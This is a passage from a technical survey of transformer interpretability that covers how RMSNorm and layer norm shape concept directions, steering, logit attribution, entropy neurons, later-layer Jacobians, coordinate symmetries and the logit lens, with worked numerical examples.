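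A weaker form of the theorem still holds. With RMSNorm and no output bias, steering for W multiplies the log-odds of every separable concept by the same positive factor, so the signs of the log-odds and the ratios between them don't change, and a pair at even odds stays at even odds.

This factor can also be 1 or greater. If h starts at (3, 4, −12, 0), the model already assigns more probability to the opposite value of the target concept. Adding 12 along the third axis shortens h from 13 to 5, which raises the off-target log-odds from 0.46 to 1.2. Adding another 12 gives (3, 4, 12, 0), which restores the original length and the off-target log-odds of 0.46. An intervention that exactly reverses the concept's component therefore leaves the log-odds of separable pairs unchanged, provided that component is orthogonal to the rest of h.

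The problem is small when steering is weak. Adding a vector that is orthogonal to h and a tenth of its length makes h only 0.5 per cent longer, so all separable log-odds shrink by about that much. Adding an orthogonal vector as long as h shrinks them by 29 per cent.

### Small changes and the null direction

The Jacobian of the norm, its matrix of first derivatives, describes the effect of very small changes. For RMSNorm it is

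J = diag(g) (I − h hᵀ / ‖h‖²) / RMS(h)

where diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix, and h hᵀ / ‖h‖² is the projection onto h. The Jacobian removes the part of a small change that points along h, multiplies what is left by the gain and divides it by the root mean square. Its null direction is h itself, so J h = 0, as one would expect from a norm that gives h and 2h the same output.

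In the example, with h = (3, 4, 0, 0), the rows of J are (0.256, −0.192, 0, 0), (−0.192, 0.144, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.4). A short step along the third axis raises the target at a rate of 0.4 and, to first order, changes nothing else. This explains why the first unit of steering in the table did so little harm. A step along the first axis, where h already has a component, raises the first entry of λ but lowers the second, even though the two axes are at right angles. For instance, adding 1 to the first entry of h gives (4, 4, 0, 0), and the second entry of λ drops from 1.6 to 1.41.

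The direction in h that raises a pair's log-odds fastest is, up to a positive factor,

w_W − (w_W · h / ‖h‖²) h

When the two words are equally likely, w_W · h is zero and the locally best direction for changing their relative probability is w_W in every context. As one word becomes more likely than the other, the best direction tilts away from w_W by an amount that depends on h. So one fixed direction can detect which word is more likely, but no single direction is locally best for changing how much more likely it is.

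A small steering step along v_W / g leaves the log-odds of all separable pairs unchanged, to first order, if the step is orthogonal to h. Otherwise these log-odds all change by the same percentage. Subtracting the component along h from the steering vector does not prevent this. The layer norm's output does not change under small steps along h, so the steering vector has the same first-order effects with or without that component.

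Layer norm has two null directions, h and the vector whose entries are all 1. The second is null because adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the result. RMSNorm lacks this second null direction, so layer norm loses one more dimension than RMSNorm does. The small constant in layer norm's denominator makes it respond very slightly to changes along h.

### The surface that holds λ

Before the gain, the output of RMSNorm always has length √d. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the operation as a projection of h straight outwards or inwards onto a sphere of that radius. For LLaMA-2, with 4,096 dimensions, the radius is 64. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, so every λ the model produces satisfies

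(λ_1 / g_1)² + … + (λ_d / g_d)² = d

Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, works out the corresponding shape for layer norm. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension, so every output λ satisfies the linear condition that the sum of (λ_i − b_i) / g_i is zero, where g is the gain and b is the bias. The bias shifts the whole ellipsoid. The small constant in layer norm's denominator puts the outputs inside the ellipsoid's surface, but the gap is tiny for typical inputs.

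Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, confirmed the geometry in practice. The output matrix maps the ellipsoid of λ vectors onto another ellipsoid in logit space, which is different for each model. They collected next-token probabilities from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, adjusted each model's outputs to fit the linear constraints of the others, and measured the distance from the outputs to each ellipsoid. Each model's outputs were closest to its own ellipsoid, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before the end of its training.

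The last-layer theorems do not include this constraint. They let λ move in a straight line along v_W, as the steering experiment on LLaMA-2 did, and such a line leaves the ellipsoid almost immediately. In later work on the geometry of softmax, Park and colleagues again let λ range over the whole d-dimensional space. They look for the vector with a given probe reading that changes the prediction least, without requiring that any h can produce it. Their results hold for the output matrix, because softmax gives a probability distribution for any vector, but they mostly concern vectors that an unmodified model never produces.

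For RMSNorm, an exact formula connects the two kinds of steering:

norm(h + RMS(h) v_W / g) = s (λ + v_W)

where s is RMS(h) divided by the root mean square of the steered vector. In other words, steering before the norm is the same as steering after it and then rescaling the result to return it to the ellipsoid. In the example, adding 12 to h corresponds to adding 4.8 to λ. This gives (1.2, 1.6, 4.8, 0), which has length 5.2. Scaling it back to length 2 gives (0.46, 0.62, 1.85, 0), in agreement with the table. The ranking of the tokens is the same in both cases, and only the temperature differs.

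Requiring the transformed vectors to lie on a sphere also rules out most of the invertible transformations of λ that left the angles between concepts undetermined in the last-layer theory. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains how Carlini and colleagues used this constraint in an attack that reconstructs a model's output matrix from its logits. Because logits are linear in λ, they determine the matrix up to an arbitrary invertible transformation. Fitting the ellipsoid leaves only a rotation undetermined, and rotations preserve angles.

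Once the gain is part of the output matrix, the ordinary angle between two probe directions at h is a real property of the model, and it limits which log-odds can be large together. In the four-dimensional example, two perpendicular probe directions of length 1 have log-odds whose squares add up to at most 4. Either can approach 2, but they cannot both exceed 1.41. This limit differs from what the causal inner product is meant to express, and the norm does not force separable concepts to be perpendicular.

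### Does the length of a vector matter inside the network?

The same kind of norm also precedes every attention step and every MLP. The forum post *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* concludes from this that a direction has a single meaning for any given MLP. The argument starts from networks with a piecewise linear activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and applies a different affine function in each. Without a norm, a vector that grows longer can pass from one region into another, so the network can treat weak and strong versions of the same direction differently. Layer norm maps all vectors along one ray from the origin to the same point, so they all fall into the same region.

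This is correct, but it covers less than the title suggests, because "monosemantic" here means only that the MLP applies the same affine function along the whole ray. A commenter pointed out that the argument applies only to a stream containing a single direction, because adding a concept vector to an existing h rotates h and can move it into a different region. The post's author agreed. Steering always involves such an addition. GPT-2 also uses a smooth variant of ReLU, so the borders between its regions are gradual.

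Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared rotating the stream vectors in a random direction with rescaling them, moving the vectors the same distance in both cases. They applied the changes at every token position in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, an open 24-layer model that uses layer norm. Vectors in these layers typically have lengths between 15 and 25. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by only 0.009, a ratio of about 43. The ratio fell to 5.4 at a distance of 5 and to 1.4 at a distance of 20.

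Length still mattered. On sentence pairs that test whether a verb agrees with its subject, a rescaling of distance 5 cut accuracy from 89.5 to 69.1 per cent, while a rotation of the same distance cut it only to 87.9. Rescaling would have had no effect at the final RMSNorm, but it has one in the middle of the network because later blocks add their outputs to the rescaled stream. If h_l doubles in length, the next block receives the same normalised copy and adds the same output, but this output is now a smaller part of the total, which changes the stream's direction at the next layer.

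The researchers also trained probes to recognise parts of speech. Probes given the full vector were 82.3 per cent accurate, and using only its direction barely reduced this, to 81.6 per cent. Probes given only the vector's length were 29.7 per cent accurate, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing.

It is unclear how far these results generalise. Rotations also affected loss more than changes of length did in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, which both use layer norm. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes of length instead did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of norm explains the difference, but both types remove length, and the models differ in many other ways. Testing this idea would require comparing two models that differ only in the norm.

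### Treating the divisor as a constant

Because h_L is a running sum, a logit could be split into contributions from each part of the network if the norm's divisor didn't depend on the whole sum. Researchers usually get around this by freezing the divisor: they run the model on a text, record RMS(h) or σ(h), and treat that number as a constant. The norm is then an affine function, and each component's contribution to the log-odds of a pair is its dot product with w_W (or w̄_W for layer norm), divided by the recorded number. This method is called direct logit attribution.

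Together with any constant terms, the contributions add up exactly to the observed log-odds. But we can't use them to predict how the log-odds would change if a component were removed. For example, if h = (3, 4, 12, 0) and one attention head wrote (0, 0, 12, 0), the head contributes zero to the log-odds along the first axis when the divisor is frozen at 6.5. Removing the head and recomputing the divisor raises these log-odds from 0.46 to 1.2.

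Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in the smallest GPT-2 model. For each attention head, they compared the frozen estimate with the actual change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49 per cent of the average true effect. If the standard deviation hardly varies, the error is probably this large because a single head has only a small effect on the logit, so the effect of even a slight change in the divisor, which rescales everything, is large in comparison. Because the measure uses single logits, some of the error may also consist of shifts common to all tokens, which would cancel in log-odds.

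### Neurons that control confidence

Some neurons affect the prediction mainly through the final layer norm's divisor. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. They call these entropy neurons, after entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

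They explain this through the output matrix, which in GPT-2 Small turns 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits. Its singular values, which measure how strongly it responds along different directions, drop to nearly zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on any logit. (Khilar mentions that the model-stealing attack measured a width of only 757 for this model, which may be related.) The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions, which makes h longer without changing the numerators of the logits. In the four-dimensional example, if no word used the fourth axis, adding 12 along it would shrink every log-odds by the same factor, from 1.2 to 0.46 for the first concept.

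To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, first with the layer norm unmodified and then with its divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two changes were about the same. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small part of the effect remained once the divisor was frozen. They found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA-2. These neurons change how confident the model is but rarely change which token it ranks first.

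One of them seems to limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong. When a passage occurs twice in a text, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident in predicting the second copy. The researchers capped this neuron's activation at its average in the first copy, and the entropy of the predictions for the second fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron normally keeps the distribution flatter, which also makes correct predictions slightly worse.

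This matters for concept directions because the last-layer theory gives no role to vectors that have a zero dot product with every difference between words. Adding such a vector to λ does not change the predictions, but adding its counterpart to h changes the confidence of every prediction. A steering vector found by comparing values of h may contain such a component, and a test that checks only which word is most likely would not reveal it.

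### Models without layer norm

Heimersheim tested whether a trained model needs to divide by the standard deviation in its layer norms. He replaced the standard deviation in GPT-2 Small with fixed averages, which turns each layer norm into an affine function. Doing this to every norm at once damaged the model beyond repair. He then disabled the norms one at a time while continuing to train the model, so that it could recover after each step. This took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

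Heimersheim's best version had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for an ordinary GPT-2 Small after the same amount of extra training. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 29.5 per cent against 30.0. On the Pile, a more varied collection of texts, the gap in loss was 0.05. He estimates that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters would have about the same effect.

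Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that keeps the standard deviation of the final stream similar across tokens. The table gives their losses on OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | Extra training, norms kept | Extra training, norms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
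| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The models without norms have lower loss than the originals here only because the extra training used the same kind of text. Their loss is 0.014 to 0.067 higher than that of equally trained models that kept their norms, and longer training did not close the gap. On a filtered version of the Pile, their loss is 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best model of each size. On the unfiltered version, the largest model without norms has a median loss close to the original's but an average loss of 130, because it is extremely overconfident on a few sequences.

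Overconfidence was a general side effect. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. Disabling the three strongest entropy neurons no longer changed the loss. This confirms that they work through the norm's division, although ordinary extra training had already weakened them. The researchers doubt that losing these neurons' effect explains all of the overconfidence.

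Once the final norm is an affine function, λ no longer has to lie on an ellipsoid, and log-odds are linear in h_L apart from a constant. The steering theorem then applies exactly to h_L, so the target does not level off and the odds of separable pairs do not change. Direct logit attribution also becomes exact, and Baroni and colleagues measured an error of 0 per cent. But these benefits apply to the retrained model, and Heimersheim does not know whether findings about it would carry over to the original. Both studies cover only GPT-2, which is much smaller and older than current models.

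Removing the layer norms takes away the geometry that the sphere provided and does not establish the right inner product. If all norms are affine, every block reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so you can again change the stream's coordinates by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights to compensate. The angles between concepts are then as arbitrary as they were at λ.

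Removing the layer norms also doesn't make earlier layers much easier to analyse. Baroni and colleagues tested this with attribution patching, a method that uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing a stream vector with the corresponding vector from another prompt. Many researchers had blamed layer norm for the method's errors, since the norm's derivative is zero along h while the actual replacement can be large. The team used 480 prompts that require the model to identify which of two people receives something, and made replacements before each block of GPT-2 Small. The estimates were no more accurate in the model without norms than in the one with them. The team concludes that the errors probably come from the other nonlinear parts of the transformer, which lie in the attention steps and MLPs between an intermediate layer and the output.

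## Why earlier layers do not inherit the last layer's geometry

The concept geometry at the last layer comes from the rows of the output matrix, but the model never multiplies h_l by that matrix. Layer l therefore has no vectors for "king" and "queen" to subtract.

Pairs of contexts exist at every layer, but the differences between their vectors don't mean the same thing in earlier layers as in the last. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," both end in a comma, so h_0 at the last position is the same vector in both. The difference is zero, although the predictions differ, because the information about sex is still at the first position. Attention steps move it to the last position over the following layers. Replacing λ replaces the whole prediction, but replacing h_l at the comma in the first context with its value from the second may not, because later attention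 steps can still read "He" at the first position.

### The later-layer map and its Jacobian

To connect h_l with the output, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, treat the rest of the network as a function. This later-layer map, f_l, takes h_l at the current position through all the remaining blocks and the final norm, while the vectors at the other positions stay as they are:

λ = f_l(h_l)

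log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = f_l(h_l) · (γ(a) − γ(b))

The second line is exact, but it is linear in h_l only if f_l is linear, and f_l contains norms, MLPs and attention steps, which are nonlinear. The function f_l also changes with the context, because its attention steps depend on the other positions.

For small changes, the Jacobian of f_l, written J_l, takes the place of the function. Adding a small vector δ to h_l changes λ by about J_l δ. The reading of a last-layer probe direction u_W therefore changes by about

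u_W · (J_l δ) = (J_lᵀ u_W) · δ

The vector q_W = J_lᵀ u_W is the probe direction pulled back to layer l. Among small steps of equal Euclidean length from the current h_l, a step along q_W raises the concept's log-odds the most.

By the chain rule, the Jacobian is a product with one factor for each remaining block:

J_l = J_norm (I + B_L) … (I + B_(l+1))

Here J_norm is the Jacobian of the final norm, B_k contains the derivatives of block k's output, and each I comes from the residual connection. Pulling a probe direction q back through block k gives q + B_kᵀ q. If every B_k were zero, every layer would share the probe direction at h_L, but in a real model each block adds a correction that depends on the context.

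A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose that only one MLP remains after layer l, that there is no norm, and that the first entry of λ is the log-odds of "queen" over "king". The MLP has a single ReLU neuron, which reads the second entry of the stream and adds to the first. For h_l = (x, y), the log-odds are

x + 2 max(0, y − 1)

When y is 0, the neuron is off and the pulled-back probe direction is (1, 0). When y is 2, the neuron is on and the direction is (1, 2), about 63 degrees away. Adding (0, 1) to h_l has no effect in the first case and raises the log-odds by 2 in the second. The Jacobian can also be inaccurate for larger steps. At (0, 0) it predicts no change from adding (0, 3), but the log-odds rise by 4 because the step switches the neuron on.

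If an attention step came before the MLP, it could add 2 to y whenever a certain word appeared earlier in the text. Two contexts with the same h_l could then have different pulled-back probe directions.

### When one direction is enough

For a concept to have one probe direction w_l at layer l, its pulled-back probes must be nearly parallel across contexts:

J_l(x)ᵀ u_W ≈ a(x) w_l, with a(x) > 0

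for every context x of interest. Suppose that this held exactly for one setting of the other positions, for all values of h_l in a region without gaps or dents. Moving h_l at right angles to w_l would then change nothing, so the log-odds would depend on h_l only through w_l · h_l. They would rise with it but not necessarily in a straight line, as a(x) can vary. The final norm already violates the exact condition, because the locally best direction at h_L tilts as one word becomes more likely than the other. For earlier layers, the condition can only be approximate.

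A fixed steering vector v only needs a positive dot product with the target concept's pulled-back probe in every context, and a dot product near zero with the pulled-back probes of separable concepts. The target's pulled-back probes can still differ a lot between contexts. Suppose the probes from many contexts all have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with each other. Their average then has a cosine of about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with each of them. A small step along the average raises the concept's log-odds in every context, but by less than half as much as the best step of the same size would.

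In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how much the best local direction varies in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They represented each of 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, by a set of words. At five depths between 20 and 95 per cent of the network, they calculated the direction that best promotes these words in each of eight contexts that don't express the concept.

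In early layers, the directions for the same concept were nearly orthogonal across contexts. In later layers they were more similar to each other than to the directions for other concepts, but in most of the models their cosine stayed below 0.2. The researchers also tested the best direction from one context in another. They measured each direction's alignment, which is the correlation between the logit changes it causes and membership in the concept's word set. In early layers, the direction from the other context had less than 10% of the alignment of the context's own best direction, and in later layers it had at most 40%.

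These results measure the variation of J_lᵀ u_W only indirectly. Shafran and Geva correct each direction for how strongly the prediction responds to different changes in h_l, and this correction varies with the context. They also measure a concept by the total probability of its words rather than by the log-odds of a pair. The direction that raises a total probability fastest depends on the current prediction even at λ, where no blocks remain. The cosines stay low in late layers too, so the correction and the use of total probability may account for much of the variation.

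Still, the variation matters for ordinary steering. In a second experiment, Shafran and Geva used 16,000 web texts and gave each concept a fixed steering vector, calculated as the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Where alignment was in the lowest quarter, adding the vector could make the concept's words less likely.

### Effects on later words

The map f_l describes only the prediction at the position where the change occurs. But attention steps at later positions also use the changed vector, so h_l has a separate Jacobian for each later prediction. No attention steps remain after h_L, so each vector there affects only the prediction at its own position.

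Shafran and Geva illustrate this with the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They added a steering vector for green at different positions and calculated its first-order effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. The prediction was more than three times as sensitive to changes at the final position as at earlier ones, but adding the vector at the word "green", seven positions earlier, had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the final position. The alignment was 0.88 at "green" and 0.14 at the final position.

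Adding the same vector in the same layer can have very different effects at different words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens, which produces a single matrix for each layer by summing the Jacobians over later positions and averaging them over contexts. This matrix leaves out the variation between contexts, which is still present in the model.

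### Additive but not linear

People often defend steering at intermediate layers by pointing out that the residual stream is a sum. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt objects that a vector v added at layer l also changes what the later blocks add. Writing h′ for the stream after the addition, the change at the last layer is

h′_L − h_L = v + Σ [block_k(h′_(k−1)) − block_k(h_(k−1))]

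where the sum runs over all blocks after l. The vector v does arrive intact, but the sum need not be any simple function of it. Hewitt attributes the nonlinearity mainly to the MLPs and the norms, and to a lesser extent to attention.

He also rejects the more cautious defence that each block at least reads from and writes to the stream linearly. An MLP does begin by multiplying its input by a matrix, but a function that begins with a linear step can still be highly nonlinear. Directions that this matrix maps to zero have no effect on the MLP's output, but if the matrix has full rank, there are no such directions.

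Hewitt himself replies to this argument that residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information, so additive changes may carry through the later layers approximately. The blocks' corrections to the Jacobian would then be small, or at least similar across contexts. The architecture allows this behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, and Hewitt regards it as an empirical claim, to be judged by how well methods such as steering work.

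*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested part of this claim with learned steering vectors for reasoning. It measured how adding a vector at one layer changed the residual stream at later layers, then compared this change with the later layers' own steering vectors. Steering at an early layer did not simply reproduce the later layers' vectors. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average changes at the last layer fell into roughly three groups, depending on which layer received the vector. Steering at the last layer itself produced the most distinctive change, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. Vectors that serve the same purpose at different layers therefore seem to work through different mechanisms.

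Steering directions for a single concept also change with depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examined models of 28 to 34 layers and found that most directions related to risk-taking were nearly orthogonal to their counterparts in distant layers. The exception was a direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. The pattern of similarities between directions within the same layer was more stable and appeared at every depth, so relations between concepts can persist while their directions change.

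### An exact linear map for each input

In one sense, a transformer is exactly linear. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) rewrites each operation in the network as a matrix times its input, where the matrix depends on the input. It then runs the model on a text and freezes these matrices at the values they take on that text.

For RMSNorm, this means treating the divisor as a constant, as in direct logit attribution. For attention, it means freezing the attention weights between positions. For an activation function such as Swish, which multiplies a number x by sigmoid(x), it means freezing the sigmoid factor, which lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the factor is about 0.88, so the frozen function multiplies its input by 0.88, which gives the correct output of 1.76. At x = −2 the frozen function multiplies its input by about 0.12.

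With everything frozen, the network becomes a chain of matrix multiplications, as long as its linear layers have no biases. The final vector is then the sum of the input token vectors, each multiplied by its own matrix. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian because he obtains them by detaching the frozen parts when computing derivatives. In Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the sum reproduced the final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

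This precision doesn't show that the model is close to linear, because for any nonzero vector x and any output y, some matrix maps x exactly to y, for example y xᵀ / ‖x‖². The detached Jacobian is more informative than an arbitrary matrix because it comes from the model's own operations. Golden found that a few directions dominate each matrix, and that many of them correspond to recognisable words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words for the leading directions in Qwen 3 14B included "bridge", "highway" and "only", the word the model predicted. In the early layers, the words were unintelligible.

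But the matrices are valid for only one input, and Golden reports that they become extremely different a short distance away. He considers this less of a problem for language models, since their inputs are always vectors of actual tokens and never points in between. His reasoning does not apply to steering at intermediate layers, which moves h_l to values that might not arise from any text.

The detached Jacobian also doesn't describe how the output responds to a change. When x goes from 2 to 2.1, the output of Swish rises by 0.109. The frozen function gives a rise of 0.088 because it leaves out the change in the factor itself, whereas the ordinary derivative gives the correct value. The ordinary Jacobian J_l is therefore the relevant one for the effect of adding a vector.

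Golden nevertheless tried steering with the detached Jacobian. He computed the matrices for the phrase "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied them to the tokens of an unrelated text, and mixed the result into that text's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, while Gemma 3 12B invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". He takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. The paper presents these as pilot results, with one example for each of three models, and each example steers with whole matrices from a single phrase. Finding a shared concept direction would require showing that the matrices from many contexts act on the same vector in the same way, which is again the condition on the Jacobians.

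### Which coordinates are arbitrary

The predictions alone determine the coordinates of λ only up to an invertible matrix, so the angles between vectors in that space are arbitrary. The norms before each block rule out most such changes of coordinates for h_l, so the angles at intermediate layers are not arbitrary in the same way.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, showed which ones remain possible in a model with RMSNorm. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection, and fold the norms' gains into the matrices that follow them. Since Q does not change the length of a vector,

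RMSNorm(Qh) = Q RMSNorm(h)

We can therefore apply Q to the token vectors and to everything the blocks write, and undo it in every matrix that reads from the stream, including the output matrix, without changing the predictions.

If a matrix changes some vectors' lengths more than others, no fixed matrix can undo it after the norm, because the correction needed depends on h. For example, the vectors (3, 4), (5, 0) and (0, 5) all have length 5. Doubling the first entry gives them lengths of about 7.2, 10 and 5, so the norm divides them by different amounts. If the next matrix halves the first entry, the vectors end up at about 0.69, 0.5 and 1 times their original normalised size. The only other change allowed is to multiply the whole stream by one positive number, which the norms cancel, apart from the effect of the small constant in their denominators.

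*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) switches from invertible to orthogonal matrices to account for normalisation. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains remain separate parameters, the only possible changes of basis are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, because a general rotation would mix coordinates with different gains. Layer norm adds a further restriction, because subtracting the mean singles out the vector whose entries are all 1. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) considers the rotations that leave this vector fixed.

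| Norms in the network | Changes of stream coordinates that preserve the predictions |
|---|---|
| All affine | any invertible matrix |
| RMSNorm, gains folded in | rotations and reflections |
| RMSNorm, gains separate | reorderings and sign flips of single coordinates |
| Layer norm, gains folded in | rotations that keep the all-ones vector fixed |
| Layer norm, gains separate | reorderings, and flipping all signs together |

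Sweeney checked the cases with separate gains on seven models. Permitted changes of coordinates altered the logits by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Flipping the signs of single coordinates in GPT-2, which is not a permitted change under its layer norm, altered them by more than 100. He notes that his theorem covers only changes of coordinates that the norms and weight matrices can absorb, so it doesn't rule out that two very different sets of weights compute the same function.

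For concept geometry, the relevant rows are those with folded gains, because folding changes neither the model's behaviour nor the stream. In an RMSNorm model, every permitted change therefore preserves the angle between two vectors in the stream. A rotation also transforms probes and steering vectors in the same way, so comparing them with the ordinary dot product gives a consistent answer.

The rotation must also be the same at every layer, because the residual connections add the layers' outputs together. *ARO* (2026) describes this as a symmetry that couples all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream. To use a different rotation for each block, Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix into each residual connection. So in an unmodified model, a cosine between vectors from two different layers, such as the 0.4 to 0.5 for the persona direction, is well defined.

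The norms measure the total length of h_l, but the matrices that follow can amplify a short component or discard a long one, so the norms don't show that Euclidean angles reflect meaning.

SliceGPT provides some evidence on whether Euclidean size indicates importance. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated each layer to order its coordinates from largest to smallest activations, then deleted the smallest. In LLaMA-2 7B, deleting 20 per cent of the coordinates raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 5.47 to 6.64. Small directions thus matter less than one would expect if size were irrelevant, but the model still uses the information they carry.

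Rotating the stream also preserves measures other than Euclidean length. The covariance matrix of a layer's activations rotates with the stream, so the inner product it defines is just as consistent, as is one built from J_l and the output matrix. These inner products generally give different angles. Turning a pulled-back probe into a steering vector requires choosing an inner product, and Wang and colleagues point out that adding the probe direction itself amounts to choosing the Euclidean one.

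## The logit lens: what it computes and what it assumes

The simplest way to get concept directions for an intermediate layer is to borrow those of the output. The logit lens does this by treating h_l as if it were h_L. It applies the final norm and the output matrix to h_l and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

P_l(y | x) = exp(norm(h_l) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(norm(h_l) · γ(y′))

The logit lens gives the model's own prediction when applied at the last layer, and the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers when applied earlier.

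The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), though *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. The lens needs no training, so researchers can apply it to any model whose weights they have.

### First results on GPT-2

The post examined the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of a plausible kind, and by the middle of the network the model's final choice was usually near the top of the ranking. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, although the text continues with "billion".

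GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up token vectors and to score its outputs, so applying the lens to an input token's own vector roughly returns that token. But the token seemed to disappear from the lens output almost immediately. After one layer, the lens distribution was already closer to the final prediction than to the input, as measured by KL divergence (how much one distribution differs from another). The post concluded that GPT-2 converts its input into a prediction immediately and then refines it.

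In an addendum, nostalgebraist softened this conclusion. KL divergence isn't a true distance, and the jump after the first layer was much smaller when measured from the input instead of from the output. The input token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,257. In a text that twice contains the words "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top-ranked token only in the last few layers. Something about the first "plasma" must have survived for the model to copy, and the word's rank at that earlier position stayed unusually high. One commenter suggested training a linear map to recover the input from each layer, since the input might be stored in directions that hardly affect the output.

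The post notes that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the logit lens would then return nonsense. It gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the stream nearly unchanged. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, also favours many small changes over one large one. For example, ten steps of size 1 add 10 to the penalty, while one step of size 10 adds 100.

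SliceGPT supports the first reason, since Ashkboos and colleagues had to add a matrix to every residual connection to give each block its own rotation. But even when blocks share coordinates, a concept's direction can change, because a block can read the concept from one direction and write it to another.

### What the lens leaves out

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, state the assumption exactly. The final representation is

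λ = norm(h_l + r_l)

where r_l is the sum of everything that the blocks after layer l add. The lens sets r_l to zero. In other words, it replaces each later block with the identity, and the later-layer map f_l with the final norm alone.

For a pair of words that differ in a concept W, in a model with RMSNorm, the lens log-odds and the model's actual log-odds are

lens: α w_W · h_l / RMS(h_l)

model: α w_W · (h_l + r_l) / RMS(h_L)

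where w_W is the probe direction at h_L, which already includes the norm's gain. The two agree on the more likely word whenever w_W · h_l and w_W · (h_l + r_l) have the same sign. The later blocks may therefore do a great deal of work without causing a visible disagreement.

In the earlier example network, a single MLP remains after layer l, there is no norm, and the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are x + 2 max(0, y − 1) for h_l = (x, y). The lens skips the MLP, so it gives log-odds of x.

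| h_l | Lens log-odds | Actual log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 4 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |

In the second row, the lens gives the right word but misses most of the evidence for it. In the third row, it shows no preference, although h_l already determines that the model will favor "queen". In the last row, it gives the wrong word.

A high lens score for a token means that h_l, once normalised, has a larger dot product with that token's unembedding row than with most others. The later layers may still ignore or cancel this component. A top ranking is also weak evidence, because some token has to come first even if h_l has nothing to do with the next word.

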